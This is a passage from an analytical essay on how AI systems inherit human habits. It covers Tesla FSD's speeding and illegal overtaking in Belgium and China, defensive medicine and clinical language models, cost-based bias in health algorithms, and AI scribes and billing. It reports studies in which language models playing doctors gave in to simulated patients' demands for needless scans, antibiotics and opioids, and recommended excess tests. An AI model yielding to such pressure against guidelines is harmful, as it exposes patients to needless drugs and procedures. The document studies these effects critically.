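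A month later the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be drove one Model 3 for three days and about 400 km, mostly to see how it behaved where pedestrians and cyclists are most exposed, and published the results in September. Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* reports that the testers used FSD's standard mode, set the speed offset to zero and switched off the feature that raises the car's speed to suit its surroundings. Neither the offset nor that feature can therefore explain the speeding they found.

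The car exceeded the speed limit in 16 of 29 zones around Brussels with a 30 km/h limit. Its top speed in those 16 zones averaged 44 km/h. Some news reports describe this figure as its average speed, which would mean its top speeds were higher. The car also exceeded the 20 km/h limit in 5 of 12 residential "home zones".

In roughly 90% of the 30 km/h zones, the screen showed too high a limit. Sometimes the car displayed the correct sign briefly before going back to 50. If 90% means 26 zones, the car displayed the wrong limit in at least 13 of the 16 zones where it sped. At 44 km/h, it was well below the displayed 50.

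That makes a misread limit the best explanation for most of the speeding. There were at most three zones where the car could have broken a limit it had correctly identified. That is too few to show a habit, but the results don't rule one out. A network trained on people who drive at 44 in such streets might do the same even with the right limit on the screen. Testers could check this by correcting the limit in the car's software and driving the same streets again. If the car slowed to 30, the cause would be the misread limit, and if it still reached 44, the most likely cause would be the training data.

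The car also stayed at or below 30 km/h in at least ten zones where it displayed a higher limit. Something other than the displayed limit must have kept its speed down, such as traffic, a narrow road or a habit learned from how fast people drive on similar streets. In the last case, imitating people would have made the car more law-abiding than following the displayed limit would have.

November's cap on speeding would not have solved this problem, because the cap depends on the speed limit the car is using. A car that misidentifies a 30 km/h zone as a 50 km/h zone may still drive at 55 km/h, nearly twice the legal speed.

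On Belgian cycle streets, drivers may not overtake cyclists. FSD repeatedly tried to, and the supervising driver stopped several of the attempts. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, quotes the group's finding that the car did not show the correct speed limit on any of the six cycle streets tested, which suggests that it didn't recognise them. In most countries, careful drivers overtake cyclists legally on ordinary streets. Copying them breaks the law only where the law is different, so training on better drivers from elsewhere would not help. The network would need examples from cycle streets, or it would need to be given the rule, as in the tests of driving models on six countries' traffic laws.

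According to the same report, FSD generally gave way to pedestrians and cyclists and behaved courteously towards them. This is consistent with a system that has learned courteous driving from people but hasn't learned some of the local rules. The evidence shows that the approved system committed these violations, but it comes from one car, one software version and a selection of roads, so it can't show how common they are across Belgium.

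### The launch in China

Tesla released FSD to some Chinese owners on 4 December 2026. According to the news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉辅助驾驶入华* (2026), the package costs 64,000 yuan and counts as Level 2 driver assistance, so the driver must supervise it throughout. In early tests, it handled the car well but had trouble with bus lanes and low obstacles.

The technology outlet 爱范儿's *64000 元的 FSD V14 入华实况* (2026) compares FSD to a skilled driver who has lost his licence and has to retake the theory test. Owners saw it change lanes across solid lines in dense traffic, and it seemed to have trouble with the marked areas where Chinese drivers wait to turn left. Owners have also reported traffic violations, but a weekend of videos can't show how common they are, since people are more likely to post a car's mistakes than an uneventful trip.

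爱范儿 concludes that Tesla did little training for Chinese roads. If so, the car should drive as cars do elsewhere, and in some ways it does. In the United States, a single solid white line usually discourages lane changes but doesn't forbid them, so a car that learned to drive there might well cross one in China.

Other mistakes FSD made in China don't look like copied American habits. It sometimes waited at a red light where Chinese rules allow a right turn, until the driver pressed the accelerator. Most American states also allow right turns on red after a stop, and drivers there make them all the time, so the car can't have learned to hesitate by copying them. It was also stricter than local drivers at pedestrian crossings, and it could get stuck at junctions full of bicycles and scooters, where drivers have to edge forward to get through. Imported American aggression can't fully explain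 a car that is too bold at solid lines but too timid at junctions. Tesla's own settings, or a failure to recognise the situation, could explain the timidity.

### Who pays when the car breaks a rule?

Drivers using FSD are responsible for how the car drives in both Europe and China. RDW says that they remain responsible and must stay in control, and China's Level 2 classification has the same effect. The Chinese blogger smoothY蓝波 (2026) advised owners in *特斯拉FSD实测拟人果断但违章频发* to make sure they had points left on their licences before switching FSD on. European type approval allows Tesla to offer a car that can exceed the speed limit by 10%, but it doesn't change the limit on the road or the driver's responsibility.

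A fine gives a human driver a reason to slow down next time. When Tesla's system is driving, the owner pays the fine, but the network doesn't respond to it, so the car does the same thing at the next sign. The fine can change the network only indirectly, if owners complain or stop paying for the system and Tesla retrains it.

Suppose that 40,000 owners each get one €60 fine a year (an invented figure) because their cars misread a zone. Together they lose €2.4 million a year, which might easily pay for fixing the fault. But no single owner can fix it, and Tesla, which can, pays none of the fines. This is a good argument for making the manufacturer pay, at least for faults that the whole fleet shares.

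The argument for fining the driver is that FSD still needs supervision. If Tesla paid every fine, owners would have less reason to watch the road, much as limits on liability seem to have made American drivers less careful. Drivers also have some control over how the car drives. Owners in China can pick one of four driving styles, the boldest of which corresponds to the mode Tesla calls "Mad Max" abroad. A driver who selects that style has weak grounds for objecting to a speeding ticket.

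It is harder to blame a driver who trusted a screen that showed 50 in a 30 zone. The law expects her to read the sign herself, but the car gave her a false reason to think her speed was legal. It might be fair to hold drivers responsible for the settings they choose and for ignoring obvious danger, and to fine Tesla when the car displays the wrong limit or starts an illegal manoeuvre that nobody asked for. The car's logs could show which happened. RDW already requires monthly reports on FSD's operation and safety instead of the usual annual ones, and it can impose measures on Tesla. If those reports included violations as well as crashes, RDW could act on a bad habit before it hurt anyone.

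## Defensive medicine in clinical models

American doctors provide more care, and especially more tests, when their patients can sue them. The best evidence comes from the military health system, where some patients can sue and others can't. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, some large language models also recommended more scans, drugs or hospital admissions than doctors or guidelines did. None of these studies shows that the models learned this from doctors who feared lawsuits.

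### What doctors say they do

In May 2003, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many malpractice claims, according to Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits*. Chan's *Defensive Medicine Practices in Pennsylvania are Common* summarises the results, which Studdert's team published in 2005. Of the 824 doctors, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, and 43% reported using clinically unnecessary scans. Among the 148 emergency doctors, 70% said they often ordered more tests than the patient needed.

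These figures probably make defensive medicine look more common than it is. The 93% is a share of doctors, not of decisions, so it would include a doctor who orders one defensive scan a month. Pennsylvania was also in a malpractice crisis, and doctors who want the law changed have a reason to say in a survey that it distorts their work.

For *Defensive Medicine and Medical Malpractice* (1994), the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, sent doctors written cases. To avoid prompting them, it did not reveal that the subject was malpractice. Doctors chose what they would do and why, with fear of a lawsuit as one of five possible reasons. The case with the most defensive answers involved a 15-year-old with a minor head injury from a skateboarding accident. Almost half the doctors would have ordered a CT scan, and 45% of those gave malpractice as their main reason,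 so about one doctor in five would have ordered a defensive scan. Most of the other cases drew far fewer defensive answers.

The agency concluded that conscious fear of liability was the main cause of less than 8% of diagnostic procedures. It considered even this figure too high, because experts had picked cases where they expected this fear to matter.

But surveys can also miss defensive medicine. Some doctors treat a written case as an exam and give only medical reasons. Others order a scan out of habit, without knowing that fear of lawsuits started the habit. *Defensive Medicine in Israel* calls this "unconscious" defensive medicine.

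Researchers can avoid relying on self-reports by comparing places with more and fewer lawsuits. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* finds that American emergency departments admitted patients with this kind of pain more often in states and years with more malpractice claims. Claims rates and admission rates both fell between 2008 and 2017, which could account for part of the link.

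A comparison like this also can't show what doctors would do with no liability at all. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that a doctor who faces a small risk of a lawsuit may be almost as defensive as one who faces a large risk. Many doctors who have never been sued seem to fear lawsuits too. Studdert's team found no link between doctors' own malpractice history and how defensively they practised. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices* (Yılmaz Başer, Başer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 128 emergency specialists in Türkiye. Only 16% had been involved in a malpractice lawsuit, but 77% had reconsidered at least one medical decision because of the possibility of one.

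### Patients who cannot sue

To measure what liability adds to medical care, researchers need a group of patients who can't sue. Active-duty members of the US military are one such group, because a 1950 court ruling bars them from suing over negligent care at military facilities. Their families and retired personnel can sue over care at the same facilities, and all three groups can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital.

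Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to estimate how doctors behave without liability. They had records from 2003 to 2013 for nearly 12 million people and focused on hospital inpatients. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes the design.

Comparing soldiers' care on and off base would mix the effect of immunity with every other difference between military and civilian hospitals. Soldiers' families can sue in both places, so comparing their care on and off base helps separate the two. The spending figures in this table are invented to show the calculation.

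| Patients | On base | Off base | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active-duty soldiers | 90 (cannot sue) | 100 (can sue) | −10 |
| Families and retired personnel | 95 (can sue) | 100 (can sue) | −5 |

Base hospitals in the example spend 5 less even on patients who can sue. Subtracting that from the soldiers' difference of 10 leaves 5 as the effect of immunity.

Soldiers who choose a civilian hospital may still differ from those who don't. Frakes and Gruber therefore also studied closures of base hospitals, where patients couldn't sue over their care. The closures moved many soldiers to civilian hospitals, where they could sue. By both methods, patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less inpatient care. They also received 22% less diagnostic testing. They did no worse on measures such as deaths and readmissions, although Frakes and Gruber don't regard that result as conclusive.

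This is the best available test of what liability adds, because L, the doctor's liability, is known to be zero when the patient is a soldier. NBER notes that military doctors are more likely to be on salary and that soldiers are healthier than most people, so the effect could differ in an ordinary hospital. The true effect may also be larger than 5%, because the same doctors treat soldiers and families on a base. If they can't switch habits between patients, some of the effect of immunity will show up in the families' care too.

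Liability can sometimes lead doctors to do less. MIT News' *Moving beyond "defensive medicine"* describes a second study by the same economists, covering about a million births in military families. Caesareans were about 4% more common at military hospitals than at civilian ones. Gruber's explanation is that doctors can also fear being sued for an operation that goes wrong.

### How the habit could reach a model

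A model trained to imitate the decisions in hospital records would copy defensive decisions along with the rest. Researchers could check this with the military records by training one model on the care of soldiers on base and another on the care of soldiers off base, then giving both models the same new patients. A second pair of models, trained on the care of families, would show how much of the gap came from other differences between the hospitals. If the remaining gap in testing was close to 22%, liability would be the likely source.

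LLMs learn mostly from text, where a doctor's motive is harder to see. A note that orders a scan "to rule out bleeding" gives a medical reason whether or not the doctor was also thinking about a lawsuit. Payment rules also shape such notes.

Defensive habits can also become accepted practice. *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a survey of American neurosurgeons, reports that 72% ordered scans solely for defensive purposes. It argues that these scans become standard over time, and gives MRI for back pain as an example. If a guideline then recommends the scan, comparing a model's recommendations with the guideline can't reveal the defensive habit.

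Models can also pick up defensive medicine from doctors' ratings. If a developer asks doctors to grade a model's answers during post-training, doctors who would order a scan to protect themselves may give better grades to answers that recommend one. So even if safety training made a model cautious, it may have done so by passing on the graders' own caution. To check, we would need to know who the graders were and what liability they faced at work.

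A model could also copy excessive testing that has little to do with liability. Waite, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, list several causes of low-value scans besides fear of litigation, including doctors' discomfort with uncertainty, patients' wish for reassurance and weak examination skills. They also cite a study in which doctors ordered 38% of trauma patients' CT scans for defensive reasons, and only 2.2% of the patients who had such scans received different care as a result. A model trained to imitate those doctors would also learn from the other 62%, some of which may have been needless for other reasons.

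### Models that ask for more

At a tumour board, specialists from several fields agree on a cancer patient's treatment. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave two small LLMs the cases of 17 patients at a hospital in Mainz, Germany. The board decided on treatment before seeing the models' advice.

The model gpt-oss-20b brought up a PET-CT, a whole-body scan for tumours, for 13 of the 17 patients. For five of them, it required the scan before giving further recommendations. The board recommended a PET-CT for one patient, and another had already had one. The other model, gemma-3-12b, brought up the scan for only three patients.

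Buhr and colleagues suggest that training pushes LLMs to reduce uncertainty and protect patients, and that the models' answers don't reflect practical limits unless the prompt describes them. They tested neither explanation. Both models received the same case information and prompt, so missing context alone can't explain why only one kept recommending the scan. Doctors' habits in the training text don't explain the difference well either, since both models probably learned from much of the same medical writing.

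The model, gpt-oss-20b, may simply not have been capable enough to choose a treatment. In seven cases it suggested more examinations instead of giving a clear treatment recommendation. A larger model might have recommended a treatment directly. Researchers could test whether the model had picked up American practice by showing the same 17 cases to American tumour boards. If those boards also wanted a PET-CT for most patients, that explanation would become more plausible.

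Extra caution was useful in one case. Gemma-3-12b flagged that nobody had followed up an incidental finding on a patient's staging scan, and the board changed its recommendation.

In *Adherence of Free-Tier Large Language Models*, Polus, Boczkowski and colleagues (2026) compared models with the European guidelines on high blood pressure instead of with doctors. In January 2026 they asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 forty questions each about the guidelines. The models got 97 of 120 answers right, but Polus and colleagues saw a "safety bias" towards aggressive treatment in the mistakes.

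Polus and colleagues give three questions as examples. In two, the models favoured drugs for patients with mildly raised blood pressure, whereas the guidelines, according to the paper, recommend three months of lifestyle changes first. In the third, the models recommended sending a pregnant woman with very high blood pressure to hospital urgently, while the guidelines say only that doctors should consider admission.

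This is weak evidence of a general tendency. One question asked for a yes or no on whether the guidelines recommended drug treatment, which left little room for "not yet". On another, ChatGPT did say that lifestyle changes came before drugs. The three questions can account for at most nine of the 23 answers that weren't fully correct.

Polus and colleagues link the bias to safety training but, again, did not test this. The models may instead have mixed in advice from another country's guidelines, in which case the bias would come from carrying advice across borders, not from liability. Asking the models the same questions about several countries' guidelines would help show whether this happened.

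Older models given Chinese cases sometimes over-treated patients and sometimes under-treated them. In *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested ten LLMs on 70 real outpatient records. They report a tendency to over-treat. One model, for example, prescribed a combination of four drugs that a patient with high blood pressure didn't need. But the models also left out essential drugs, in 5 to 24 of the 70 cases depending on the model. A doctor worried about being sued for failing to treat would be unlikely to make that mistake so often.

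*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give in to patients. Each of 19 LLMs played an emergency doctor, with the relevant guideline in its prompt. Another LLM played a patient who kept demanding, over ten exchanges, something the guideline advised against. Across 1,425 conversations, how often the models gave in depended on the request.

| Patient's condition | Request | Models gave in |
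|---|---|---|
| Migraine-type headache without warning signs | CT scan | 44.0% |
| Viral sinus infection | Antibiotics | 37.9% |
| Recent back pain without warning signs | Opioids | 27.2% |

This order could reflect American liability law, because a doctor may fear a lawsuit over a missed brain tumour more than one over a needless scan, and opioids also carry legal risks. But opioids are more obviously dangerous than a scan, so a model trained on data unaffected by lawsuits might produce the same order.

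Two other results count against the legal explanation. First, the simulated patients used five tactics, and all five worked about equally often, between 35% and 39% of the time, although those rates combine the three conditions. One tactic was to express fear of a catastrophe such as a brain tumour, which should have worked especially well, at least for scans, if the models had absorbed doctors' dread of a missed diagnosis. Second, the rate at which models gave in ranged from 0%, for two of them, to 100%. Such a wide range suggests that post-training matters more than the medical text that most of these models probably share.

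Giving in to patients may itself be an inherited habit. Waite and colleagues cite Australian general practitioners who felt compelled to order scans that patients asked for, even when they didn't agree with the request, but that pressure comes from patients and not from the law. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with patients who describe the same headache and ask for nothing. This would show whether a model over-tests by habit or orders the scan only when patients press for it.

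None of these four studies varied the country or the patient's right to sue, which would test the effect of liability more directly. Researchers could give a model the same case twice, stating in one version that the patient can sue for negligence and in the other that he can't, and ask both times what is best for him. Changing only the country would be a weaker test, because guidelines, equipment and rates of disease also differ between countries.

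If a model ordered more tests for a patient who could sue than for an otherwise identical patient who could not, it would have learned a connection between lawsuits and testing. Ordering the same tests for both would not rule out defensive medicine. A model can copy defensive testing from records that never mention the law, and mentioning the law in a prompt would then probably not change which tests it orders.

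### Checking decisions against outcomes

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for needless heart attack tests without asking about anyone's motives. They used an algorithm to estimate each patient's probability of having a heart attack, then looked for low-risk patients whom doctors had tested and high-risk patients whom they hadn't.

A mismatch doesn't prove the doctor was wrong, because the doctor may have noticed something the records leave out, such as how ill the patient looked. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore checked what happened to the patients afterwards. Low-risk patients whom doctors tested did not benefit, while high-risk patients whom doctors left untested went on to have serious problems, including death.

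They confirmed this with a natural experiment. Staff on some hospital shifts test more patients than staff on others, and patients have little control over which shift they get. The researchers could therefore compare similar patients who had different chances of being tested, and see whether more testing improved their health.

The study found both too much testing and too little, which matters for anyone trying to correct a model trained on these decisions. In the earlier testing example, a needed test brings a benefit of 19 units and a needless one does 1 unit of harm. Suppose 800 patients each have a 1% chance of disease and 200 each have a 20% chance. Testing a patient in the first group then loses 0.8 units on average, and testing one in the second group gains 3.

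| Policy (invented figures) | Low-risk patients tested | High-risk patients tested | Total tests | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' current practice | 300 | 100 | 400 | 60 |
| Half as many tests for everyone | 150 | 50 | 200 | 30 |
| Tests for high-risk patients only | 0 | 200 | 200 | 600 |

If a developer saw 300 needless tests and made the model less willing to test in general, patients would be worse off. Giving the same number of tests to different patients brings twenty times the benefit.

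Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that incentives alone can't easily explain this pattern, and that doctors make systematic errors of judgement. They suggest that doctors assess risk too simply and give too much weight to obvious signs, such as chest pain. This fits the threshold model of defensive medicine, in which a well-informed doctor who fears lawsuits tests too many low-risk patients but has no reason to skip the high-risk ones.

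Liability could still play a larger part if it varies between patients. A lawyer may find it easier to blame a doctor for missing a heart attack in a man with chest pain than in a woman who only felt tired. Doctors who understood this would over-test the first kind of patient and neglect the second, even if they judged risk perfectly. Researchers could test this by repeating the analysis on military patients. If doctors focused too much on chest pain even in soldiers who couldn't sue, errors of judgement would be the better explanation.

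Researchers could use the same method to audit an LLM. They would give it past cases, with only the information available at the time, and compare its recommendations with predicted risk and with what happened to the patients. When the model recommends a test that nobody carried out, there is no result to check, so the researchers would have to rely on later events, such as a heart attack in the following month, or on variation between shifts. The audit would show which recommendations to change, but not where the model learned them.

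### The case for keeping the habit

A hospital that patients can sue may want a defensive model. Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine ‘Work’?* describes research showing that doctors who spent more faced fewer malpractice claims in six of seven specialties. Among internists, the fifth who spent the least (about $19,000 per hospital admission) had a 1.5% chance of facing a claim the next year, compared with 0.3% for the fifth who spent the most (about $39,000).

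If the extra spending caused the difference and had no other benefit, a doctor with 50 admissions a year (an invented figure) would spend an extra $1 million to lower the risk of a claim by 1.2 percentage points, or about $83 million per claim avoided. Patients and insurers would pay most of the cost of protecting the doctor.

Liability can also offset another bad incentive. Doctors effectively earn more for caesareans than for other births, and Gruber suggests that fear of lawsuits may bring the number of caesareans closer to the right level. If a developer removed only the effect of liability from an obstetric model, the effect of pay would remain, and the model might recommend too many caesareans. It is also unclear whether correcting for liability should make such a model recommend more caesareans or fewer. Harvard Medical School reports that obstetricians who performed more caesareans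 faced fewer claims, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that doctors immune from lawsuits perform more of them. Doctors may misjudge what protects them, or the obstetricians with fewer claims may have differed in other ways.

Some of the extra tests may also be worth keeping for medical reasons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that most defensive medicine has some benefit, though usually a very small one for its cost. Removing it will occasionally mean missing a serious illness. The military results make this less worrying, but they may not hold for older patients, because soldiers are mostly young and healthy.

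### When doctors follow the model for legal cover

An AI system's advice changes the legal risk of the doctor who receives it. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, analyse this with a simple model of a doctor who receives a diagnosis from an AI system. If the system gives no explanation, a doctor who follows a wrong diagnosis can blame the system and may share the liability with its manufacturer. A doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis bears the full liability.

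Let *p* be the probability that the system is right, L the cost of full liability and S the doctor's share when both are wrong. Following the advice costs (1 − p) × S on average, and rejecting it costs p × L. The doctor therefore does better by following it whenever

p > S/(S + L)

If L is 30 and S is 6, the threshold is 1/6. *p* can also be the doctor's own judgement after examining the patient, in which case a doctor who is 80% sure the system is wrong still has a legal reason to follow it. Wei and colleagues regard such strategic agreement as a new form of defensive medicine.

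For a needless scan, S may be close to zero, because few patients sue over a scan that finds nothing. If a model has learned to recommend defensive scans, doctors would then have a legal reason to order nearly all of them, including those they would have skipped without the model. But the same reasoning is also a case for removing the habit. If the model advises against a scan, a doctor who agrees has some legal protection that she wouldn't have had alone. However, she may also defer to the model when she has noticed something it missed.

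Wei and colleagues' solution is a system that explains its conclusions as well as a colleague would. A court could then expect the doctor to spot a bad explanation, so she would be liable for her own mistakes and would have a reason to think for herself. In their model, she does better by checking the advice herself if her diligence, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds

(1 − pE)/((1 − p)E + 1 − pE)

where E measures how good the explanation is. For a system that is right 70% of the time, the threshold is 0.5 with a perfect explanation and 0.81 with one half as good. These numbers follow from assumptions about how diligence and explanation combine, not from observations of doctors. The solution also returns full liability to the doctor, and with it the ordinary fear of lawsuits that produced defensive medicine in the first place.

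A model used in many hospitals could also change the legal standard of care. Courts usually judge negligence by what a conscientious average doctor would have done, and Studdert's team warned that the more often doctors order marginal tests, the more likely those tests are to become the standard. If one widely used model recommends a CT scan for every minor head injury, and most doctors follow it, a doctor who doesn't scan becomes easier to sue. Each hospital may be right to keep the habit for its own protection, but when many hospitals do so, they increase the legal risk they are trying to avoid.

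Lawmakers could break this cycle more easily than a developer could. The Office of Technology Assessment considered giving selected clinical guidelines more weight in malpractice trials, to better protect doctors who followed them. It expected only small savings, because few situations are clear cases of wasteful defensive medicine. In those few situations, such a rule would let a developer remove the habit from a model without leaving doctors more exposed to lawsuits.

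Elsewhere, the hospital could keep its legal protection separate from the medical advice by using a model trained on outcomes and setting the testing threshold itself. An American base hospital could then use a lower threshold for a soldier's husband than for the soldier, because the extra test would protect nobody in her case. The hospital would have to explain this difference to the husband if he was offered a scan that his wife wasn't.

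## Medical records written for payment

In the United States, a record that shows a sicker patient or a more complicated visit usually brings in more money, and doctors and hospitals write their records accordingly. A model trained on those records learns to predict what people wrote down, which isn't always what was wrong with the patient. Doctors who let AI tools write their notes also bill a little more than before. This probably isn't mainly because the tools copy old billing habits, although nobody seems to have tested this directly.

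### How a diagnosis earns money

In *Policy brief*, Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) describe how the main American payment methods reward what goes into the record. Under fee-for-service, an insurer pays a doctor for each visit, and pays more if the doctor codes the visit as more complex. Hospitals often receive a fixed amount per stay that depends on the patient's diagnosis group, so recording an extra complication can move the stay into a higher-paying group. Under risk adjustment in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the government's insurance for older Americans, insurers receive a sum per member that rises with the member's recorded diagnoses.

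Risk adjustment is meant to stop plans from profiting by avoiding sick people, as they would if they received the same sum for everyone. But it also rewards *upcoding*, or recording a patient as sicker, or a visit as more complex, than the facts justify. Economists often use the word more loosely for any extra coding prompted by payment, accurate or not.

Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that the same person gets a risk score 6% to 16% higher in a private Medicare plan than in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors. They tracked the average score of whole counties as private plans grew, rather than comparing the members of each type of insurance, because healthier people may prefer private plans. Switching insurance doesn't make a county's population sicker, so its average score should stay the same. If 10% of a county's people switch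 to private plans and the county's average score rises by 1% (invented figures), the scores of those who switched must be about 10% higher than they would have been in traditional Medicare.

This is good evidence that payment changes records, but it doesn't show which records are right. Doctors in traditional Medicare may record too few diagnoses, since most of them gain nothing by listing every old one.

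### Predicting the record instead of the disease

Training a model on outcomes avoids copying doctors' decisions only if the outcome label describes what happened. In hospital data, "the patient had a stroke" usually means someone entered a code for stroke. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) argue in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that measurement errors like this can lead a model to reproduce and even magnify human mistakes.

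Beer, in *On the Hazards of Proxies II*, sets out the steps behind a stroke code. A patient has to have symptoms and decide to seek care, and a doctor has to order the right test and make the diagnosis. Somebody then has to record it. Ignoring false diagnoses, we can write

P(code) = P(stroke) × P(seeks care) × P(diagnosed) × P(coded)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose two people each have a 2% chance of a stroke. The first sees doctors readily, and her three later probabilities are 90%, 90% and 95%. The second avoids doctors, and his are 50%, 70% and 95%. Her chance of a stroke code is 1.5% and his is 0.7%. A model that predicts codes perfectly will rate her as more than twice as likely to have a stroke, although their risks are equal.

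Mullainathan and Obermeyer's own stroke model showed signs of this. A history of cardiovascular disease predicted a stroke, as expected, but so did accidental injuries, colonoscopies and sinusitis. Sinusitis is unlikely to cause strokes, but people who see a doctor about blocked sinuses are probably also more likely to see one about a numb arm, and so to have a stroke diagnosed.

Payment affects most of these steps. Insured people seek care that they wouldn't buy at full price, which economists call moral hazard. Fees and fear of lawsuits both encourage doctors to order tests, and coding rules affect what doctors write down. If a hospital used such a model to decide who to offer preventive care, the offers would go first to people who already get plenty of care. Those people would then have more tests, which would find more mild strokes, and a model retrained on the new records would rate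 them even higher. The problem should be smaller for severe strokes, because most people who collapse end up in hospital whatever their habits.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found a large effect of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex illnesses. Mullainathan (2021) estimates that algorithms for choosing these patients covered more than 100 million people.

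The algorithm in the study predicted each patient's medical costs over the coming year, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more. It did not use race. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically.

The scores were fair as predictions of cost. In the top 5%, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so they had to be sicker to reach the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the threshold were equally sick, which raised the share of Black patients to 46.5%.

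Changing the target of the prediction also helped. The researchers trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the algorithm's manufacturer to try a target that combined health and cost, which removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients with a given score. A count of chronic conditions isn't a perfect target either, because a condition enters the record only when a doctor diagnoses it.

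These results are for software from the 2010s. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule barring health organisations that receive federal money from discriminating through such tools. Removing race from a model's inputs is not enough to comply, since this algorithm was biased without using race.

Payment rules are the reason insurers hold detailed cost data, which makes cost a convenient target for prediction. But Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the gap in spending came from barriers that poorer patients face in getting care, and from discrimination and mistrust. Most of these causes would remain under a different fee schedule, so most of the algorithm's bias did not come from payment incentives.

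### Why American notes are so long

The effect of payment is clearer in the notes that doctors write about each visit. Stanford Medicine's *U.S. doctors saddled with four times the amount of note-taking* (2018) reports that American notes were on average four times as long as those in other countries, according to data from Epic, a record-software company with customers worldwide. Medical Xpress (2018) reports the researchers' explanation that notes abroad tend to contain only essential clinical information and leave out much of the text that American doctors add for billing and compliance.

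Because the comparison covers a single brand of software, the software alone can't explain the gap, but patients, specialties and malpractice law still differ between countries. American clinicians use the software for 90.2 minutes a day, compared with 59.1 elsewhere, according to ACEP Now's *U.S. Clinicians Spend More Time with EHR Than Counterparts in Other Countries*. That is about one and a half times as long, but their notes are four times the length, so they probably copy most of the extra text or insert it from templates. Henry, writing for the American Medical Association, describes an analysis of more than 104 million notes in which 50.1% of the text repeated earlier text about the same patient.

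A change in the billing rules offers a rough test of whether billing made medical notes longer. Since 2021, the billing level of an office visit has depended on the difficulty of the medical decisions or the total time spent, and much less on how fully the doctor writes up the patient's history and examination. If billing caused the length, notes should have shrunk. Epic Research's *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain Bloated* concludes that they were still bloated. The study examined 1.7 billion notes, according to Healthcare Dive.

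So either billing contributed less to long notes than doctors thought, or doctors kept writing them out of habit after the rule changed. The second explanation is plausible because the software still had the templates from before the change, and organisations that cut back on templates and copying got shorter notes. Doctors also still had other reasons to write long notes, including risk adjustment and fear of lawsuits.

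A language model trained to continue such notes would learn to write long ones. It would also learn to repeat earlier notes, because copying predicts the next word well when half the text is a repeat. An old diagnosis that doctors carry forward for years would look like a current one. The model could not distinguish sentences a doctor wrote for a colleague from those written for an insurer.

Developers can instruct commercial tools to be brief, so these tools don't necessarily behave like this. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a study of 100 emergency clinicians, notes written with an AI tool were about 690 characters shorter than those written without one, but still averaged over 9,400 characters.

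### What AI scribes do to bills

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the doctor to check. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,565 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. It measured billing in relative value units, which determine doctors' fees, and compared how billing changed for adopters and for the other doctors.

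Doctors who adopted a scribe billed an extra 1.81 units a week, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare rates. UCSF puts this at 5.8% more units from 2.8% more visits, so about half the increase came from seeing more patients and half from billing more for each visit. Insurers did not reject a larger share of the claims. The doctors chose whether to use a scribe, so those who expected to gain most may have signed up first.

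A study of 8,581 clinicians at five sites found a smaller gain. Those who adopted AI scribes brought in $167 more a month by seeing more patients, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*. We can't tell from that figure whether they also coded each visit at a higher level.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* reports much larger numbers for six health systems that adopted scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 for returning ones. But the analysis has no comparison group, the billing rules changed in the middle of the period, and scribes spread widely only near the end. Trilliant Health's earlier work found that one of those top codes, for level 4 visits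 by returning patients, grew from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits to doctors' offices between 2018 and 2023. Much of the rise would probably have happened without AI.

HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* summarises an analysis of about 62 million people's claims by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a group of insurers. Inpatient costs per member rose by 9% from 2023 to 2024, and the association attributes about a fifth of that to more intense coding. At the hospitals where recorded complexity grew fastest, the share of maternity patients with a code for anaemia from blood loss rose from 4% in mid-2022 to over 12% by early 2025, with no matching rise in treatment. Medwave (2026) puts the extra spending on maternity claims at roughly $22 million.

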